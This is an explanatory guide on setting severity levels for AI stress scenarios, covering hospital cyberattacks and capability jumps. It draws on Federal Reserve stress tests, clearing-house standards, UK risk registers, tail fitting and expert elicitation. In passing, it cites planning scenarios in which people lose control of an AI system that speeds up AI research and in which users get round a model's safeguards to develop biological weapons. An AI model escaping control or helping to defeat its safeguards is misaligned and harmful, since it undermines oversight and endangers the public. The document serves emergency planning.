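# How severe should an AI stress scenario be? Setting severity levels for misuse and capability jumps

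## What a severity level is and why planners must choose one

A stress scenario is a hypothetical series of harmful events that planners use to test a plan or an institution. Banks use stress scenarios to check whether their capital would last through a recession, and governments use them to check whether hospitals, power supplies and police would cope with an emergency. Researchers have begun to write them for artificial intelligence too. A scenario's severity level is how extreme the planner makes it, measured on a stated scale such as percentage points of unemployment, the number of hospitals without working computers, or a percentile of an expert forecast. Planners must choose this level themselves, and their choice determines much of what an organisation later buys, staffs and rehearses.

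Suppose an official in a national resilience unit must write one misuse scenario, in which people deliberately use AI to cause harm, and one capability-jump scenario, in which the abilities of AI systems rise further or faster than the recent trend implies. For the first, the official chooses a criminal gang that uses an AI model to break into hospital computer systems. For the second, a company finds that its newest model far outstrips the last one. Either outline could describe anything from a bad week to a national emergency, and the preparations needed depend on which. If the attack takes one hospital's records offline for three days, paper forms, an outside contractor and sending ambulances to the next town will probably be enough, and the exercise ends with a recommendation to print more forms. If forty hospitals lose their records for six weeks, the next town's hospital is down too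 and the contractor is needed at thirty-nine others, so the official ends up asking for reserve staff, offline equipment and a ranking of hospitals that a minister has signed in advance. Similarly, a model six months ahead of the trend calls for quicker testing, while a model several years ahead may call for a decision within days on whether the company can keep running it. That decision would need a named person who has the legal power to make it and has practised doing so.

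In finance, a scenario's severity more openly affects how much money a firm must hold. Judge, in *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, writes that in bank supervision the regulator usually supplies an adverse scenario, the bank supplies its data, and the regulator uses its own model to estimate how the bank would fare. A bank that would not stay well capitalised must usually build up capital by holding back dividends and share repurchases. Clearing houses (also called central counterparties) stand between the two sides of a trade and pay if one side fails. CPMI-IOSCO's *Resilience of central counterparties (CCPs)* (2017), guidance from two international committees of central banks and securities regulators, requires them to hold enough money in advance to cover the default of the one or two participants that would cost them most in the stressed market.

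The required sum can grow faster than the shock. If a defaulting participant loses 10 on a position and has posted 6 in collateral, the clearing house must cover the remaining 4. If the price move doubles, the loss is 20, the collateral is still at most 6, and the clearing house must cover 14. In British emergency planning, the chosen severity affects what equipment and people are needed. According to the Royal Academy of Engineering's *Building resilience*, government departments and local resilience forums use official worst-case scenarios to write response plans and build the capabilities to carry them out.

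### What a scenario contains, and what it is not

A planner can attach a severity level to either the shock or its consequence. The shock is the event that the planner imposes, such as an attack, a new model or a surge on the power grid. The consequence is the harm that follows, which also depends on the response. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), which introduces the country's public list of emergencies, describes a change in the estimated consequence of one such event. Officials raised the impact score for a failure of water infrastructure to 5, the top of the scale, because further analysis showed much larger effects on essential services than they had expected.

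Fixing both the shock and the consequence is a bad idea, though a common temptation. If the scenario states that the gang attacks forty hospitals and that four hundred patients die, nothing the participants do can change the result, so the exercise doesn't test their response. A planner who fixes only the shock lets the response determine the consequence. Sometimes a planner cares only about the consequence (four hundred deaths, from whatever cause) and can fix that while leaving the cause open.

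Likelihood is the probability that an event at least as severe as the scenario happens within a stated period. It normally falls as severity rises, but the two are separate quantities, and a planner has to report both because a word like "catastrophic" describes only severity.

A stress scenario describes an event to prepare for; it is not a forecast. The UK government's *National Risk Register* (2023) describes its scenarios as "not a prediction of what is most likely to happen". *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) takes the same position on AI. It presents three plausible emergencies for the US government to prepare for, without claiming that they are certain to happen: loss of control over a system that speeds up AI research, a foreign actor's theft of a powerful model, and users getting round a public model's safeguards to develop biological weapons. If no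 theft occurs, a forecaster who expected one was wrong, but a planner who prepared for one may still have chosen well.

A stress scenario also differs from a danger threshold, which is a level of capability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. AI developers set these thresholds and test each model against them. In the loss-of-control scenario of Wasil and colleagues, the previous generation of models had already scored "high" for autonomy and cybersecurity under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, one such set of thresholds. Developers use a threshold to decide when to act, while planners use a scenario, which is a course of events in the world, to test whether acting would be enough. A scenario can begin with a model that crosses a threshold or with an old model that crossed none but that somebody has found a new use for.

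### Three official standards of plausibility

Institutions that have run stress scenarios for years nearly always use the word "plausible" to limit severity. In bank supervision, the phrase is "severe but plausible". The Basel Committee's *Stress testing* (2026), the current text from the international body of bank supervisors, defines an adverse scenario as economic and financial conditions significantly worse than a baseline, and requires scenarios to be "sufficiently severe but plausible" for the objective of the exercise. This means the scenario must be far worse than anyone expects but still possible in a way that somebody can describe.

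Clearing houses and other financial market infrastructures use an "extreme but plausible" standard for their stress scenarios. CPMI-IOSCO expressly decline to define the phrase. They come closest when they ask for scenarios extreme enough to stress every identified source of risk while keeping "a level of plausibility that supports using the results for risk management". A scenario is therefore plausible enough if managers can act on the results. The committees concede that this judgement is often subjective and ask that people who know the markets make it. The standard also assumes that a very large participant has already defaulted, and the market conditions that are plausible then are much worse than those that seem plausible in calm markets.

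The UK's standard for national emergencies is the reasonable worst-case scenario, which the government describes as "the worst plausible version of a risk, after excluding highly unlikely extremes". In an internal method document published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), the officials who run the process ask for a "challenging yet plausible manifestation of the risk", based on appropriate background information.

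These phrases are not quite interchangeable. A bank supervisor starts from the expected course of the economy and makes it worse until the test is meaningful, whereas a British risk owner starts from the worst imaginable version and discards variants until the rest is reasonable. The two methods may not arrive at the same severity. The standards also differ on whether to include extreme conditions. Clearing houses must include them, but the UK government's *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA) 2025 edition* (2025) applies the reasonable worst case to health hazards only "once extreme or implausible variations have been discounted". The Bank of England's *Operational resilience* uses two of the standards in a single sentence, "severe" for ordinary firms and "extreme" for market infrastructure.

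None of the phrases contains a number, though some bodies add their own, as the US Federal Reserve does in the numerical guides for its bank scenarios. Leaving numbers out is reasonable, because the Basel Committee expects the design to depend on the purpose of the test, the data and the period, and one figure would suit few of the institutions that had to use it. But without a number, two organisations can both claim to meet the standard at very different levels. The Investment Association (2024), the trade body for British fund managers, found that its members read "severe but plausible" differently. Clearing houses have used the same vagueness to push back against regulators. Their trade association, CCP12, said that some of the tests in draft guidance were not plausible scenarios at all, according to Finextra's *Central counterparties call for proportionality in resolution rules*. Both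 trade bodies are interested parties, and CCP12's members would have had to pay for the harsher tests, but regulators have little basis for rebutting them when nobody has defined the standard.

An AI planner in Britain may also have no official AI scenario to copy. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that in February 2026 an MP asked whether the next National Risk Register would include scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system. The minister, Dan Jarvis, replied that the register already referred to AI as a chronic risk. A chronic risk is a long-term challenge that gradually weakens a country, and the government assesses it by a separate method. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) followed in July. The guide to it still lists the evolving impact of AI as chronic, though the officials responsible for each sudden emergency must show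 how AI could worsen it. A planner who wants a reasonable worst case for AI misuse or a capability jump therefore has to recast a long-term risk as an event with a date before any of the official wording applies.

### Percentiles, return periods and horizons

Planners can use numbers to specify the severity that these phrases leave vague. A percentile is the value below which a stated share of a probability distribution lies, so 5% of outcomes exceed the 95th percentile. The tail is the far end of the distribution, where outcomes are rare and large. A return period is the average time between events of at least a given size. If the distribution describes the worst event of each year, a percentile can be converted to a return period. For example, the chance of an event at or above the 99.5th percentile is 0.5% in any one year, which makes it a 1-in-200-year event (1 / 0.005 = 200).

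The phrase "1 in 200 years" misleads people because it makes the event sound too remote to matter to them. A planner should consider the probability over the plan's horizon, the period over which the plan has to hold. (This is different from an AI model's "time horizon", described below.) If the yearly probability is *p* and the years are independent, the chance of at least one such event in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Over ten years, that gives 1 − 0.995¹⁰, or 4.9%, for a 1-in-200-year event and 9.6% for a 1-in-100-year event.

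| Percentile of the yearly worst event | Yearly probability | Return period | Chance within 2 years | Chance within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90th | 10% | 10 years | 19.0% | 65.1% |
| 95th | 5% | 20 years | 9.8% | 40.1% |
| 99th | 1% | 100 years | 2.0% | 9.6% |
| 99.5th | 0.5% | 200 years | 1.0% | 4.9% |
| 99.9th | 0.1% | 1,000 years | 0.2% | 1.0% |

The conversion also works in reverse, which helps when an official source gives a probability for some other period. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* defines likelihood as the chance that a scenario happens at least once in the assessment window, which is five years for accidents and natural hazards and two for deliberate attacks. The UK government gives a pandemic from an unknown pathogen a likelihood of 5–25%. Over five years, that is equivalent to 1.0–5.6% a year, or a return period of 18 to 98 years. An attack with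 the same score has a return period of roughly 7 to 40 years because its window is shorter. Comparing only the scores of an AI misuse scenario and an accidental one would miss this difference in return period.

Return periods need a process that repeats under roughly constant conditions. Floods come close to meeting this requirement, but AI does not because the systems change from year to year. An expert can still give a 95th percentile for how capable the best AI model will be at the end of next year, meaning that the expert sees a 5% chance of a higher value. That value is not a 1-in-20-year event, because the forecast applies to a single date and not to a process that repeats every year.

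### Too mild and too severe

A planner can make a scenario too mild or too severe. A scenario that is too mild doesn't test the parts of the plan that might break. The best-documented case is banking before 2008. The Basel Committee's *Principles for sound stress testing practices and supervision* (2009) reports that scenarios banks had labelled "severe" typically produced losses of no more than one quarter's earnings, and usually much less. A bank can absorb such a loss without touching its capital, so banks passed the tests but learned almost nothing about whether their capital was sufficient. The scenarios also assumed stress that ended too soon and markets that did not fall together. An organisation that makes this error prepares too little and has a test result that wrongly suggests it has prepared enough.

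When a scenario is too severe, every plan fails it. If all computers in the country stop for a year in the official's hospital scenario, a well-funded plan and a useless one both fail, and the exercise gives no reason to prefer either. An overly severe scenario can also misdirect money, because capital that a bank holds against a near-impossible crash can't be used for anything else. Probably more often, the people in charge don't take the scenario seriously. At the same banks whose scenarios were too mild, the Basel Committee found that risk managers had trouble getting senior managers to accept harsher ones, and that boards often regarded extreme or innovative scenarios as implausible. The committee was writing with hindsight, from industry discussions, questionnaires and supervisors' own knowledge, and gave no count of how many boards behaved this way. Still, the two findings together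 strongly suggest that worry about overly severe scenarios helped make the banks' scenarios too mild.

An organisation's willingness to test a severe scenario depends partly on whether it could act on the result. US regulators ran their first supervisory bank tests in early 2009, in the middle of the financial crisis, and made them rigorous. Judge attributes this to the $700 billion Congress had already given the Treasury, which could use it to recapitalise any bank that fell short and could not raise funds elsewhere. Without such a backstop, she argues, regulators hesitate to run a public exercise that may reveal bad news. An official with no remedy for a large capability jump is under the same pressure to write a smaller one into the scenario. It would be better to keep the large jump and record the lack of a remedy as a finding.

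The two errors suggest a rough rule. A severity level is useful for comparing plans when at least one plan the organisation could afford would pass and at least one would fail. Following this rule often means writing the same scenario at two or three levels. Levels that every affordable plan would fail are still useful for reverse stress tests, in which planners assume the plan has failed and work out what events would cause that. The Basel Committee recommends these tests to banks as a way to find their core vulnerabilities.

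Planners can also choose the wrong type of scenario. Before COVID-19, the UK's worst-case pandemic scenario was an influenza-like illness, on the assumption that a plan for influenza would overlap considerably with a plan for any other airborne disease. The UK government explains that officials later changed the scenario to a more generic pandemic that could take a broader range of forms. Raising the number of influenza cases would not have covered those other forms. The government also builds some capabilities around consequences that many emergencies share, which is close to what defence planners call capability-based planning.

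### Putting a scale on AI

The natural scales for misuse are consequences already used for other emergencies, such as deaths, cost, or days without a service. A capability jump is harder to place on a scale because it is a shock with no fixed consequence. It also exists only relative to a trend, so a large rise that the trend predicted is not a jump. Wasil and colleagues give a clear scale and level in their loss-of-control scenario, where the older AI system had made a company's AI research two to three times faster and preliminary estimates for the new one put it at ten times. But they do not set out to argue for exact likelihoods, so a reader cannot tell whether a factor of ten is a moderately bad case or a wildly unlikely one, or what would have changed if they had written five.

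Planners can measure a jump against the trend in either of two published measures. METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own, times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and runs AI models on the same tasks. It then fits a curve relating a model's success rate to how long the tasks take a person. The model's time horizon is the task length at which that curve crosses a stated success rate, often 50%. A 50% time horizon of two hours means that the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. It does not mean that the model can work for two hours or do half of someone's job. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines scores on many standard tests into one number per model by estimating together how hard each test is and how capable each model is. Its zero point is arbitrary,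 so planners can describe a jump in points but not as a doubling. Both measures track capability, which is part of the shock, and neither includes an estimate of harm.

The official starts with the scale, because "very severe" means nothing until it is stated in hours, points, deaths or days. The official then picks a level, using past crises if there are comparable ones or the percentiles of expert forecasts if there are not. The official also checks how likely the scenario's events are to occur together. A scenario that combines a capability jump, an attack and a failed response, each at the 95th percentile, may be far rarer than one in twenty, or not much rarer if each tends to bring on the others. Finally, the official checks what evidence supports the level. A 99th percentile looks the same whether an economist computed it from decades of unemployment figures or six colleagues settled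 on it in a meeting. The economist has a track record, meaning enough observed outcomes of the process to estimate how often each size occurs. The colleagues may have none, and if they cannot agree on the probabilities, or on a model to generate them, they are working under deep uncertainty and need a reason for their severity level other than a percentile.

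## Setting severity from past crises

A common way to choose a severity level is to look at how bad similar crises have been. A level taken from history is easy to defend in a meeting, because nobody can call an event impossible once it has happened. The method has six steps:

1. Choose the class of past crises that count as the same kind of event as the scenario.
2. Choose one variable that measures how bad each crisis was.
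3. Sort the crises by that variable and read off the values for the severe ones.
4. Scale those values to today, usually by turning them into rates or ratios. (Ten hospitals out of 200 is a worse outage than ten out of 1,000.)
5. Adjust for present conditions, such as a weakness that did not exist in earlier crises.
6. Write down what the scenario leaves out.

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, has published its reasoning for nearly all of these steps, so its bank scenarios are a good example of the method.

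### The recession approach

The Federal Reserve calls the harshest scenario in its yearly test of large banks "severely adverse". Its *Policy Statement on the Scenario Design Framework for Stress Testing* (2013) explains how officials build this scenario from past recessions, a method called the recession approach.

The class of past crises is post-war US recessions. The policy statement lists nine, from 1957 to 2009, and labels four of them severe:

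| Severe recession | Fall in real GDP | Total rise in unemployment |
|---|---|---|
| 1957–58 | 3.6% | 3.2 points |
| 1973–75 | 3.1% | 4.1 points |
| 1981–82 | 2.8% | 3.3 points |
| 2007–09 | 4.3% | 5.1 points |

In the other five recessions, unemployment rose by 1.4 to 2.4 points, so a clear gap separates the severe cases from the rest.

The choice of class probably affected the severity level more than any later step. A list that began in 1929 would include the Great Depression, when roughly a quarter of US workers had no job, and the severe cases would look very different. There are fair reasons to leave the Depression out. For example, the United States had no federal deposit insurance when it began, and bank runs caused much of the damage. But leaving it out is a judgement about which past events could happen again, and a table of recessions can't settle that.

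The list also implies a rough frequency of one severe recession every 14 years, since four began in the 56 years between 1957 and the policy statement. Four recessions are too few to estimate the rate precisely. If severe recessions arrive at random and at a constant rate, four in 56 years is compatible with a true average anywhere from about one every five or six years to one every fifty.

Officials chose the unemployment rate as the variable. They considered it the best single summary of bad economic conditions, and noted that the committee that dates US recessions had traditionally given more weight to labour-market data than to GDP. Falls in GDP are also harder to compare across decades, because they depend on how fast the economy could have been growing at the time. Unemployment is already a percentage, so it needs little scaling.

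The rule for unemployment has two parts. The rate rises by 3 to 5 percentage points over six to eight quarters, with about 4 points as the typical rise. If that does not bring it to at least 10%, officials in most cases raise the peak to 10%, the average level reached in the three most recent severe recessions. With *u* for the starting rate and *d* for the chosen rise, the peak is the larger of *u* + *d* and 10%. A rise of 4 points gives the following results:

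| Starting rate | Starting rate plus 4 points | Peak in the scenario | Actual rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5% | 7.5% | 10% | 6.5 points |
| 4.5% | 8.5% | 10% | 5.5 points |
| 6% | 10% | 10% | 4 points |
| 8% | 12% | 12% | 4 points |

Either part alone would make the scenario too mild at some point in the economic cycle. With only a fixed rise, a scenario written at the end of a long boom would peak at about 7.5%, milder than several recessions on the list. A fixed peak alone would raise unemployment by only one percentage point if it were already 9%, and the Federal Reserve considered and rejected that option for this reason.

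The 10% floor also deliberately makes the test harsher in good times. Banks tend to take on hidden risks during a boom, and a test that became harsher during a recession would push them to cut lending when the economy most needed it, an effect economists call procyclicality. Officials can also move within the range of 3 to 5 points, going higher when they think risks have built up across the financial system and lower early in a recovery. The Federal Reserve's *Amendments to Policy Statement on the Scenario Design Framework for Stress Testing* (2019) made the lower option more specific. Officials now expect to use less than 4 points when unemployment is high, the labour market is strengthening and banks have recognised, or are recognising, their unusual loan losses.

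Because of the floor, a scenario that starts with unemployment below about 5% contains a larger rise than any recession on the list. Several commenters on the 2019 amendments objected that this made scenarios implausible. The Federal Reserve replied that recent scenarios looked "plausibly severe" beside past recessions and financial crises in the United States and abroad. This reply implicitly widens the comparison from American recessions to crises anywhere. That is reasonable, but it implies that the original list was too narrow to justify the severity level.

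Events soon supported the harsher view. In early 2020, US unemployment rose from 3.5% to more than 14% in two months, well past the 10% the rule would have given. It then fell below 10% by August, far faster than in the scenario, so the real recession was worse at its peak but much shorter. It was caused by a pandemic, unlike any of the severe recessions on the list.

### Why not a fixed probability?

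The Federal Reserve could instead have set severity by percentile. In this "probabilistic approach", economists take a baseline forecast from a large model of the economy and pick a scenario with a stated chance of occurring, such as 5% or 1%. The Federal Reserve gave several reasons for preferring the recession approach. Unlike a percentile, that approach guarantees a recession of a specified severity. People usually think about bad economic outcomes as absolute levels rather than distances from a forecast, so a percentile is hard to choose and a recession is easier to explain. The estimated probabilities also depend on the model.

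These problems can combine. Suppose baseline unemployment is 4% and one model's 95th percentile is 6%, which would hardly test a bank. A second model, with wider errors around the same baseline, has a 95th percentile of 8%. A bank's capital requirement would then depend on which model the economists had picked, and few outsiders could tell whether they had picked well.

One commenter on the 2013 statement wanted the same tail percentile every year and thought careful calibration and supervisors' judgement could overcome these drawbacks. The Federal Reserve kept its recession approach for the severely adverse scenario but allowed percentiles as one option for a milder scenario. Its strongest reason seems to be the objection about models, which applies even more to AI because the models are newer. The recession approach also has a drawback, which is that officials cannot say how likely their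 scenario is. A planner who follows this approach should at least report the crude frequency in the historical record, with its wide range.

### Variables that need a different history

A single list of crises may not suit every variable. House prices fell in some post-war recessions but not in others, so the typical fall in a severe recession would understate the danger to banks with large mortgage books. In 2019 the Federal Reserve therefore used a separate class of "housing recessions", which it identified in 1980–85, 1989–96 and 2006–11. It also divided house prices by disposable income per person. The guide is for this ratio to fall by 25% or to its lowest point in the 2007–09 recession and its aftermath, whichever is the larger fall.

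This guide can produce a fall larger than any in the recent American record. Officials defended it by arguing that plausible scenarios are "not limited to those that have already occurred". If prices have climbed far above incomes, they have further to fall, and the drop could exceed the worst past one. An AI planner can use the same reasoning. The harm from a past attack is a poor predictor of the harm from the next if hospitals have since doubled the number of services they run on the same software.

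The Federal Reserve accounts for present conditions by adding what it calls salient risks, which are dangers that look unusually large this year but would barely appear in a scenario based only on past recessions. Past examples include an oil-price shock, a severe recession in the euro area and a sharp slowdown in China. Officials change only a few variables in the recession scenario to represent such a risk. They accept weaker evidence for including one during a long boom, since a boom can hide weaknesses. One commenter in 2019 wanted more extraordinary shocks, such as a war with North Korea or a collapse of the Bitcoin market.

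Banks with large trading businesses face an additional shock to market prices, and its history shows how quickly a worst case can go out of date. In the first exercises, officials told these banks to use price changes from the second half of 2008 but did not specify the individual shocks, so the banks applied the instruction differently and the severity varied. For the 2012 and 2013 tests, the Federal Reserve supplied more than 35,000 separate shocks, still mostly from late 2008, a period it described as having "no parallels in modern financial history". But by 2011 the extra interest that investors demanded on eurozone government and bank debt had passed its 2008 level, and officials had to make that part of the shock larger.

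The last step is to write down what the test omits. The test concentrates on losses from loans and market prices. It leaves out most operational failures and the risk that a bank cannot raise cash quickly. The Federal Reserve tells banks to cover such risks with other tests, and adds that no single stress test can include every risk a financial company faces. Planners often skip this step because it produces nothing for the exercise itself, but it helps stop a board from assuming that the company is safe because it passed the severe scenario.

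### The 2026 scenario

In the Federal Reserve's *2026 Stress Test Scenarios*, investors suddenly lose their appetite for risk and a severe global recession follows. Unemployment rises 5.5 percentage points, from 4.5% at the end of 2025 to 10% in the third quarter of 2027. Share prices fall about 58% in the first three quarters. House prices fall 30% and commercial property prices 39%. Officials tested 32 banks against this scenario.

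The 10% floor determined the unemployment figure, because even the largest rise in the 2013 range, 5 points, would have brought the rate only to 9.5%. Officials had more discretion over other variables. In 2025 they had proposed new guides that give ranges for several of them, including the peak of a stock-market volatility index and the extra interest that medium-grade companies pay compared with the US government. For the 2026 scenario, they chose values in or near the upper third of these ranges.

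Their reasons belong to the fifth step of the method. Share prices had risen about 41% in two years, house prices were about 37% higher than five years before, and companies were paying unusually little extra interest to borrow. Officials wanted a harsher scenario in those conditions, both out of general caution and to avoid adding to procyclicality. No calculation supports a choice such as "the upper third", so it is easy to criticise as arbitrary. But readers can see and dispute the range, the position within it and the conditions that led to it, which is more than most scenario writers offer.

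The new guides were still a proposal when the scenario came out. The Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025) had invited comment on them and on the models used in the test. The scenario was consistent with both the 2019 statement and the proposed one. The Federal Reserve (2026) made the changes final on 30 September 2026, by a vote of six to one according to Campbell's *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (2026).

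The final rules are largely the same as the proposal, according to the Brazilian news report *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade* (TNOnline). The Federal Reserve will ask for public comment on its scenarios every year. It will test banks with large trading businesses against two market shocks and count whichever produces the larger loss. From 2028 it will also average each bank's results over two years. It expects the changes to cut the yearly swings in capital requirements by about half without materially changing the total. Michael Barr, a board member, voted against the changes and said they would significantly weaken the test.

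The dispute is partly about whether those being tested should see the scenario early. The Federal Reserve published its proposed 2026 scenarios for comment, and its *Review of Comments on Proposed 2026 Stress Test Scenarios* records five responses. Publication lets outsiders find mistakes and makes officials explain their choices. But a commenter warned in 2019 that banks could adjust their businesses to improve their results without reducing their risks. The same problem would arise if a regulator told AI companies in advance which attack they would face. The regulator would keep most of the benefit of publication by releasing its method for setting severity and withholding the year's details until the test begins.

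### Borrowing a level from another test

Some scenarios have too little history to set severity this way. Private markets, in which investors lend to companies or buy them without going through public exchanges, have grown mostly since the 2008 crisis, so planners have no severe crisis in them to use as a benchmark. For its 2026 private markets scenario, the Bank of England therefore matched the overall severity to that of its other stress tests. The scenario also includes a setback to AI development.

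The Bank's method sets a scenario's severity separately from its story. No past recession has included a setback to AI development, so past crises cannot show how severe one would be. The Bank matched the overall severity to tests that people already accept, so it could use a new story without having to defend a new severity level. Managers can also compare the results with those of earlier tests.

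But a borrowed level can be no better than the tests it comes from. Borrowing works best when the new scenario does damage through familiar variables, such as share prices and company defaults. An official writing the hospital scenario could borrow a level from an existing plan for a long power cut, because both events leave hospitals without computers and both can be measured in days. For a capability jump, there is no obvious test to borrow from. The Bank's scenario offers little help because it concerns AI falling short of expectations, which is nearly the opposite.

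### Going beyond the worst recorded case

A future crisis could be worse than any on record. If the record covers fifty years and the planner wants a 1-in-200-year event, the planner has to estimate something larger than anything in the data. Planners usually do this by fitting a curve to the largest past events and extending it.

For losses with a heavy tail, meaning that events many times the usual size are rare but not negligible, the curve is often a power law. Above some threshold *m*, the chance that a year's worst loss exceeds *x* is proportional to *x* raised to the power −*a*, where *a* is called the tail exponent. A smaller exponent means a heavier tail. Doubling *x* cuts the chance to a quarter if *a* is 2, but only to a half if *a* is 1.

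From this the planner can work out how much worse one return period is than another. In any one year, a 1-in-20-year loss is ten times as likely as a 1-in-200-year loss. If both lie above the threshold, the ratio of the two losses is 10 raised to the power 1/*a*:

| Tail exponent | 1-in-200 loss as a multiple of the 1-in-20 loss | If the 1-in-20 loss is £100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 3 | about £320 million |
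| 1 | 10 | £1 billion |
| 0.7 | about 27 | about £2.7 billion |

A planner with a good estimate of the 1-in-20 loss could therefore defend a 1-in-200 scenario of £320 million or £2.7 billion, depending on the exponent. The two losses would call for entirely different preparations, and care elsewhere in the scenario would not make up for choosing the wrong one.

A short record of losses gives only a rough estimate of the exponent. Suppose the planner has ten past losses above the threshold, they do follow a power law, and the best estimate of the exponent is 1. The standard 95% confidence interval then runs from about 0.48 to 1.71. Using those limits in the formula makes a 1-in-200 loss anywhere from about 4 to about 120 times the 1-in-20 loss. With a hundred losses, the range narrows to between 7 and 17 times. Few kinds of crisis have a hundred recorded cases, and the four severe recessions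 on the Federal Reserve's list are far too few for a useful estimate.

The planner also has to choose the threshold above which events are included. A low threshold brings in more events and makes the estimate look more precise, but many of them will be ordinary mishaps that reveal little about disasters. Raising it removes those mishaps but leaves too few events for a reliable estimate. Sensible analysts can choose different thresholds, and their exponents will then differ.

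A power law also has no upper limit, although most real harms do. An attack cannot close more hospitals than the country has. With an exponent of 1 or less, the curve has an infinite average, so the average of past losses never stabilizes as the record grows, and one new event can outweigh all the earlier ones. Cutting the curve off at a physical maximum is right in principle, but planners then need evidence for where that maximum lies.

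Tail fitting is still useful because it gives a planner a reason to go beyond the worst recorded case and a rough idea of how far. It should produce a range of severity levels, each listed with its exponent, because reporting only the middle figure hides the most important assumption in the scenario. The method can't be used when the record contains no events, since there is nothing to fit a curve to.

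### Influenza and COVID-19

British pandemic planning shows what can go wrong even when the severity level is high enough. Before 2020, pandemic influenza topped the country's register of emergencies. Past influenza pandemics were a natural basis for planning, since they had occurred in 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009. In the government's 2011 strategy, the reasonable worst case was that up to half the population would fall ill and up to 2.5% of those would die if no treatment worked. In a population of 66 million, that is about 825,000 deaths.

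The United Kingdom recorded roughly 235,000 deaths involving COVID-19 by the end of 2023. This toll is not strictly comparable with the planning figure, which assumed little effective treatment, because the real toll came after lockdowns and vaccines. Still, the planners clearly did not assume too few deaths.

COVID-19 differed from the scenario in other ways. People without symptoms spread it widely. It took longer than influenza to make people ill, and many patients needed hospital care for weeks. Doctors had no vaccine and no stock of drugs known to work against it. These features changed what a government could usefully do. In the influenza plan, officials assumed that nobody could stop a pandemic from spreading, so they prepared mainly to cope with many sick and dead people. They did little to prepare for mass testing, contact tracing or closing much of the economy, which became central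 to the response.

The register had a separate entry for new infectious diseases, but its severity level was far too low. The 2017 public edition gave a toll of up to 100 deaths. That figure is consistent with the record, since SARS, a coronavirus that spread in 2003, killed fewer than 800 people worldwide and none in Britain, but it is hard to defend as a worst case. Planners therefore had a severe scenario for the wrong disease and a very mild one for a disease closer to the right one. Even a crude extrapolation beyond past outbreaks of new diseases would have suggested a scenario much closer to what happened.

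The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's Module 1 report, published in July 2024, criticised the reliance on a single scenario. It found that planning had focused on dealing with the effects of a disease, with too little thought given to preventing its spread. It also concluded that the government had virtually abandoned its 2011 strategy when the pandemic arrived. It recommended that the UK government and the devolved administrations move away from single reasonable worst-case scenarios and assess a wider range for each kind of risk, including how several risks might combine and how they would affect vulnerable people.

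A serious defence of the old approach is that planning for severe influenza still produced capacity that people could use. Parliament passed the Coronavirus Act within a week in March 2020, partly because officials already had a draft law for an influenza pandemic. Hospitals drew on masks and gloves from the influenza stockpile, although it contained no gowns. Plans for staff absence and large numbers of deaths also carried over. A government with no pandemic scenario would have had less to work with, and preparing separately for every possible disease would cost a great deal.

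The defence holds only for capacity that depends on the size of a crisis alone, such as mortuary space, which is useful whatever people die of. The need for contact tracing also depends on how the crisis unfolds. If the scenario had assumed two million deaths, officials would have planned for more mortuaries and still had no system for tracing contacts. The inquiry's remedy therefore seems right, at least for a small number of scenarios that differ in how the harm spreads and in its size.

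An official who based the hospital scenario only on WannaCry and NotPetya, the two destructive cyberattacks of 2017, would risk repeating the influenza mistake. The official could use those attacks to choose a defensible number of hospitals and days, but would still need a second scenario in which the attack spreads in another way. The official would have to set the severity of that scenario and acknowledge that it was not derived from the 2017 attacks.

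## Setting severity from percentiles of expert forecasts

When no past crisis resembles the scenario, planners can ask experts what they expect and take the severity level from the upper end of their answers. An official who wants a level for a capability jump has few earlier jumps to look up. But the official can ask people who follow AI closely how capable the best system will be in a year, and how much higher it could plausibly go. Each expert answers with a probability distribution, and the official reads off a high percentile. The procedure runs as follows:

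1. Write a question that somebody can answer with a number once the date has passed.
2. Pick a panel of people who know the subject and do not all think alike.
3. Get a full distribution from each expert and not only a best guess.
4. Pool the distributions into one.
5. Choose the percentile that sets the scenario's level.
6. Record the experts' reasons and the planner's own choices.

The Federal Reserve rejected percentiles for its main bank scenario partly because they depend on the economist's model. Percentiles of expert forecasts have a similar weakness, since they depend on who is on the panel and how the planner pools the answers.

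### The question and the panel

It is better to ask experts "How many hospitals in England will the largest cyberattack of 2027 leave without patient records for more than 72 hours, according to the health department?" than "How bad could an AI cyberattack on hospitals get?", because two experts who agree about everything could still answer the second question with different numbers. The first question leaves out AI because investigators often cannot tell whether attackers used an AI model, and a question about "AI-enabled" attacks might therefore never get an agreed answer. The official can ask separately how much AI adds.

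Some quantities have no agreed measure. Experts disagree, for example, about what "artificial general intelligence" means. To forecast when it will arrive, the Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly surveys a large panel of AI experts and other forecasters, gave the panellists a definition and asked when more than half of the panel would agree that such a system exists (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). That makes the question answerable, but answers to questions about other people's opinions are easy to misreport. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* criticised the institute over an earlier question of this type. An expert who expects a quarter of colleagues to pick a scenario has not given that scenario a 25% chance, and the institute later corrected its wording.

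Seniority may be a poor guide to choosing the panel, although most organisations would invite the most senior people they can find. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018) asked 76 people to forecast events on the Great Barrier Reef, such as starfish numbers and water temperatures, and later compared their forecasts with the real figures. Neither years of experience nor self-rated expertise predicted accuracy. The most accurate participants were people no colleague had recommended as experts. Participants had recommended more than twice as many men as women, although the men were somewhat less accurate on average.

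The study also suggests a panel can be small. Groups of five to nine did as well as the full group of 58 participants who finished. About a quarter of participants dropped out between rounds, so Hemming and colleagues recommend recruiting ten to twelve. An AI panel may need a few more, because its members are likely to disagree about how AI works as well as the numbers.

### The IDEA protocol

The reef study used the IDEA protocol ("investigate", "discuss", "estimate" and "aggregate"). It is a version of the Delphi method, in which experts answer privately, see one another's anonymous answers and then answer again. In *A practical guide to structured expert elicitation using the IDEA protocol*, Hemming, Burgman and colleagues (2017) recommend IDEA for organisations with modest budgets and note that researchers have also used it in biosecurity, engineering and political forecasting.
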